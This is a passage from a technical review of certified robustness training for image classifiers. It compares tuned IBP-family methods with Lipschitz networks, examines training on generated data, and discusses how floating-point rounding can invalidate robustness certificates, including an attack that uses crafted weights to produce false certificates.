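| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | IBP | 25.92 / 17.87 | 34.24 / 20.79 | 26.77 / 19.82 | 32.12 / 21.60 |
| | CROWN-IBP | 25.62 / 17.93 | 32.38 / 20.71 | 28.44 / 22.14 | 30.82 / 22.20 |
| | SABR | 28.85 / 20.46 | 40.61 / 28.86 | 30.58 / 20.96 | 42.10 / 27.42 |
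| | MTL-IBP | 37.56 / 26.09 | 39.80 / 30.45 | 35.97 / 27.73 | 39.75 / 30.67 |

The older methods had been under-tuned. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained 8.7 points of clean accuracy and 3.8 points of certified accuracy over its CTBENCH result. Its lead over plain IBP in certified accuracy grew from one point to five, so tighter bounds help more at small radii than they appeared to in CTBENCH. One reason for the gains is that the hyperparameter search restored the ordinary classification loss, which recent recipes for IBP and CROWN-IBP had dropped. Kaulen and colleagues got similar results when they reran the published settings in their own code, so the software does not explain the gains.

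At the two small radii, only SABR and MTL-IBP networks are on the combined Pareto front. SABR is better at high clean accuracy, and MTL-IBP reaches slightly higher certified accuracy. At 8/255, all four methods have networks on the front, with IBP and CROWN-IBP ahead where clean accuracy is high. One IBP network there has 62.20% clean and 28.33% certified accuracy. On MNIST at radius 0.3, retuned plain IBP reached 94.00% certified accuracy, about the same as AD-CERT's 93.98%.

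Tuning can matter more than a new training method. On TinyImageNet, retuned MTL-IBP has 2.5 points more certified accuracy than AD-CERT, the best distillation method on that measure, at almost the same clean accuracy. But on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, AD-CERT is still about half a point ahead. Some of the best settings were at or near the edge of the search range, so a wider search might find better networks. For MTL-IBP, α was about 0.001, the lowest value allowed, on TinyImageNet and up to 0.5, the highest, on CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

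#### Tuning on the test set

Kaulen and colleagues chose settings by accuracy on the test images, a practice they describe as common in the field but clearly problematic. Such a search tends to pick settings that happen to suit those images. To check the effect, they repeated the search on CIFAR-10 with a randomly chosen fifth of the training images held out for tuning.

The resulting curves were strictly worse for every method at 2/255 and worse almost everywhere at 8/255. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated performance, but they show the drop only in plots and don't give a number for it.

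The standard deviation across three training seeds was at most 0.5 points, so the best of ten equally good networks could, roughly estimated, score about 0.8 points above their average by luck alone. The measured penalty may also include the effect of training on fewer images, since the paper doesn't say whether the final networks were retrained on the full training set.

Lipschitz results involve selection too. SortNet's published 40.39% at 8/255 is the best of eight runs, 0.3 points above the median.

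#### The gaps with SortNet

Retuning barely changes the certified-accuracy gaps on CIFAR-10. This table uses the retuned MTL-IBP network with the highest certified accuracy on each benchmark:

| Benchmark | SortNet | Retuned MTL-IBP | MTL-IBP's lead in CTBENCH | Lead after retuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.72 / 56.94 | 79.10 / 64.61 | 7.47 | 7.67 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 54.84 / 40.39 | 51.87 / 35.74 | −4.98 | −4.65 |
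| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 25.69 / 18.18 | 39.75 / 30.67 | 9.55 | 12.49 |

At 8/255, 300 tuning trials narrowed SortNet's five-point lead by only a third of a point, and the network that achieved this has three points less clean accuracy than SortNet. Poor tuning is therefore unlikely to explain the lead. At 2/255, the main change is lower in the ranking, where CROWN-IBP was level with SortNet and is now four points ahead.

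The comparison is uneven because SortNet's figures come from its 2022 settings and Kaulen and colleagues tested no Lipschitz networks. Tuning SortNet equally thoroughly could only widen its lead at 8/255 and narrow its deficit at 2/255. To close that deficit, SortNet would have to gain twice as much certified accuracy as CROWN-IBP gained over CTBENCH.

The nearest equivalent on the Lipschitz side is a study by Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2024), *On the Scalability of Certified Adversarial Robustness with Generated Data*. They varied training length, network size, dropout and the learning-rate schedule, but did not run an automated search. Without extra data, their SortNet reached 39.72% at 8/255 after 3,000 epochs and 39.05% after 6,000, so longer training alone did not help.

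### Generated training images

The main purpose of that study was to test whether images from a diffusion model improve certified accuracy. The model had learned only from the CIFAR-10 training set, so the experiment added no new photographs. In each epoch, 70% of the training images were generated and 30% were real, with the total number unchanged. Altstidl and colleagues tested LOT, a network with orthogonal layers, and a GloRo network with the LiResNet architecture in ℓ2, and the ℓ∞-distance net and SortNet in ℓ∞. These are the best results for each, as clean and then certified accuracy:

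| Dataset | Norm and radius | Network | Original data | With generated data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 36/255 | LOT | 77.21 / 64.53 | 81.42 / 69.05 |
| | | GloRo | 79.33 / 65.21 | 80.28 / 68.12 |
| | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ∞-distance net | 57.34 / 34.25 | 62.02 / 37.53 |
| | | SortNet | 53.38 / 39.72 | 53.29 / 41.32 |
| | | SortNet, no dropout | 56.09 / 37.44 | 54.75 / 41.78 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 36/255 | LOT | 46.60 / 32.92 | 50.68 / 36.56 |
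| | | GloRo | 51.57 / 36.41 | 51.71 / 38.90 |
| | ℓ∞, 8/255 | ℓ∞-distance net | 25.99 / 9.36 | 27.73 / 10.47 |
| | | SortNet, no dropout | 24.93 / 9.20 | 27.58 / 17.28 |

Certified accuracy rose in every row, but some baselines are weak. The distance net's 34.25% is almost six points below its best published result, and the version with generated data is still below that result. The eight-point gain for SortNet on CIFAR-100 starts from a network without dropout, and removing dropout lowers the CIFAR-10 result by 2.3 points when there is no extra data. The 41.78% on CIFAR-10 is more convincing because it exceeds SortNet's published record by 1.4 points. Without dropout (ρ = 0), this network is an ℓ∞-distance net trained with SortNet's recipe.

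#### Why the extra images help

Generated images improve certified accuracy partly by reducing overfitting. Removing dropout from SortNet increased the gap between training and test accuracy from 4.2 to 12.9 points. With generated images, this gap mostly disappeared, and the network without dropout then outperformed the one with it. Across the networks, Altstidl and colleagues found that certified accuracy generally improved most where the gap shrank most. Using more than a million generated images added almost nothing, but training for more epochs usually helped.

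*A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024) observes that the leading Lipschitz networks tended to underfit. Overfitting becomes a problem as networks grow, for example in the larger LipNeXt models on CIFAR.

Another explanation, from Hu, Leino and colleagues, is that generated images are easier to classify on average, so a network that must keep its outputs smooth uses less of its capacity on hard images that it could not make robust anyway. They got worse results from generated images alone than from a mixture of real and generated images. This is compatible with Altstidl and colleagues' finding that generated images alone still gave better results than real images alone.

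The extra data also seems to have different effects in the two norms. With it, LOT classified more test images correctly, and its certified radii stayed similar. SortNet's clean accuracy fell slightly, but its certified radii grew.

#### The failed test with MTL-IBP

Altstidl and colleagues also tried generated data with MTL-IBP at 8/255. Certified accuracy fell from 35.08% with no generated images to 32.04% with 100,000 and to zero with five million. Clean accuracy rose from 53.69% to 94.60%. They conclude that MTL-IBP cannot benefit from generated data.

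That conclusion is too strong. A clean accuracy near 95% is typical of ordinary training, and a network seems unlikely to reach it if half its loss came from IBP bounds at 8/255. The robust part of the training may never have taken full effect, for example because the radius did not increase as intended. Altstidl and colleagues also stopped verification after 24 hours, so several of the intermediate figures cover only part of the test set.

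In the same experiment, doubling the training to 520 epochs without generated data raised MTL-IBP to 54.68% clean and 35.95% certified accuracy, slightly above both AD-CERT and the retuned networks. SortNet's lead over this network is 4.4 points without generated data and 5.8 points with it.

### Differences in size and architecture

The families also use networks of very different sizes. The standard convolutional network for IBP-based training has about 17 million parameters on CIFAR-10. SortNet's six fully connected layers have about 121 million, and the LipNeXt models range from 64 million on CIFAR-10 to two billion on ImageNet.

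Network size alone probably doesn't explain SortNet's lead at 8/255, since doubling the width of the IBP family's network changed certified accuracy there by less than a percentage point. At 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues repeated their search with narrower, wider, shallower and deeper networks. The wide version gave very strong trade-offs, but the standard network still made up more than half of SABR's Pareto front. The limit of 300 seconds per image in this test may have favoured smaller networks, which are easier to verify.

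In ℓ2, a larger network helps somewhat more when there is extra data. In the generated-data study, the largest GloRo network certified 1.1 points more than the smallest without generated images and 1.5 points more with them.

### Certificates in computer arithmetic

Computers store most real numbers approximately, as floating-point numbers with a fixed number of significant bits. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, explains that rounding can invalidate a certificate either by making the certifier miscalculate its bound or by making the network's outputs differ from the exact ones that the proof describes.

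#### Errors in the bound

A Lipschitz certificate can overstate the certified radius if the power method stops before its estimate has risen to the true spectral norm. For example, a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.9 has norm 1, but four iterations starting from (1, 1) give an estimate of 0.985. With ten such layers, the product of the estimates would be 0.86 instead of 1, and the certified radius would be 16% too large.

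Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It starts with A₀ = W and repeatedly computes Aₖ = Aₖ₋₁ᵀAₖ₋₁, which squares the spectral norm each time. The Frobenius norm is never smaller than the spectral norm, so

‖W‖ ≤ ‖Aₙ‖_F^(1/2ⁿ).

For the same matrix, this bound falls from 1.345 to 1.001 in four iterations. If the calculation stops early, the certificate is smaller than it could be but still valid. Murray runs the iteration in 64-bit arithmetic and adds a bound on its rounding error. This took 19.5 seconds for a CIFAR-10 network, compared with tens of hours using exact fractions.

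Computing a matrix exponential from a shortened series also introduces an error. If the skew-symmetric matrix A has a norm of 1 and the series stops after A⁵/120, the result differs from the exact exponential by at most 1/720. Over 20 such layers, the Lipschitz constant could reach 1.028, so a certified radius calculated with a constant of 1 could be almost 3% too large. Brau and colleagues note that SOC recomputes the shortened series for every input, so the error occurs at test time as well as in training. Including the error in the Lipschitz constant would make the certificate sound.

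Rounding can reduce a computed Lipschitz bound to zero. In *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks* (2025), Tobler and colleagues describe a network with one input x and two logits, w·x and −w·x, where w is tiny. The prediction changes at x = 0, but the GloRo code of Leino and colleagues computed a bound of 0, which would certify any radius wherever the margin is positive. Tobler and colleagues' own certifier, which has a machine-checked proof of correctness, gives a bound of about 7.3 × 10⁻¹².

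In IBP, ordinary rounding can move a lower limit up or an upper limit down, so the interval may no longer contain every possible value. A sound program prevents this by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up at every step. Kaulen and colleagues used α,β-CROWN for all their final certified accuracies, and Murray lists it among the verifiers that assume exact arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations.

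#### Errors in the network

Even an exactly calculated bound can fail if the network's own arithmetic rounds. Jia and Rinard showed this for complete verifiers in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020), by searching for inputs almost exactly at the certified distance from a decision boundary. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein, in *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022), found adversarial examples inside certified radii that rounding had inflated. Szász and colleagues, in *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025), hid behaviour in networks that appears only in certain computing environments, such as those that add numbers in a particular order.

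Lipschitz certificates are usually conservative, so they might remain valid despite rounding errors. Murray tested this on three networks that Tobler and colleagues' certifier had certified, and found false certificates only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. At the standard radii, a search among ordinary 8-bit images found none.

An attacker who controls the weights can exploit rounding to produce false certificates. Murray added a bias of one million to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and cancelled it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this has almost no effect, but 32-bit floating-point numbers near one million are 1/16 apart, so much of the original signal is lost to rounding. The network's accuracy was still 98.33%, and the certifier approved 9,549 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of them, Murray found another image within the radius that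 the network classified differently. The same method produced 370 false certificates on CIFAR-10, or 7.9% of those issued.

#### The price of a sound certificate

Murray's solution is to subtract a bound E on the rounding error from the margin, so that the certificate requires

margin − L·ε − E > 0,

where L bounds how fast the difference between the two logits can change. E must hold for every input within the radius. Running the network once in 64-bit arithmetic at the input gives a tighter E.

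The next table compares the certified accuracy of this method with that of DeepPoly, a verifier that uses linear bounds, on the same 32-bit networks. DeepPoly has to certify only the ℓ∞ box inside the ℓ2 ball. Its 32-bit column also leaves out some rounding errors, which makes its figures too favourable.

| Network | ℓ2 radius | Lipschitz, exact arithmetic | Lipschitz, 32-bit | DeepPoly, exact arithmetic | DeepPoly, 32-bit |
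|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 95.40% | 95.31% | 97.09% | 96.73% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 79.08% | 49.43% | 17.49% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 27.52% | 41.26% | 3.00% |

The Lipschitz certificate loses less because its rounding error enters as a single term at the end. DeepPoly adds an error term for every multiplication, and these terms grow through the layers. However, these networks were trained with GloRo, so the table doesn't show how much an IBP-trained network would lose.

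Neither method lost any certified accuracy in 64-bit arithmetic, but neither certified any images in 16-bit, so 64-bit is a simple choice for benchmark evaluations. Murray's certifier rejects any network in which a layer's number of inputs times the relative rounding error reaches 1. For bfloat16, the format used to train LipNeXt, that happens at 256 inputs if every operation rounds to that format. Many chips reduce the error by adding up 16-bit products in 32 bits, but Murray's proof doesn't yet cover that case.
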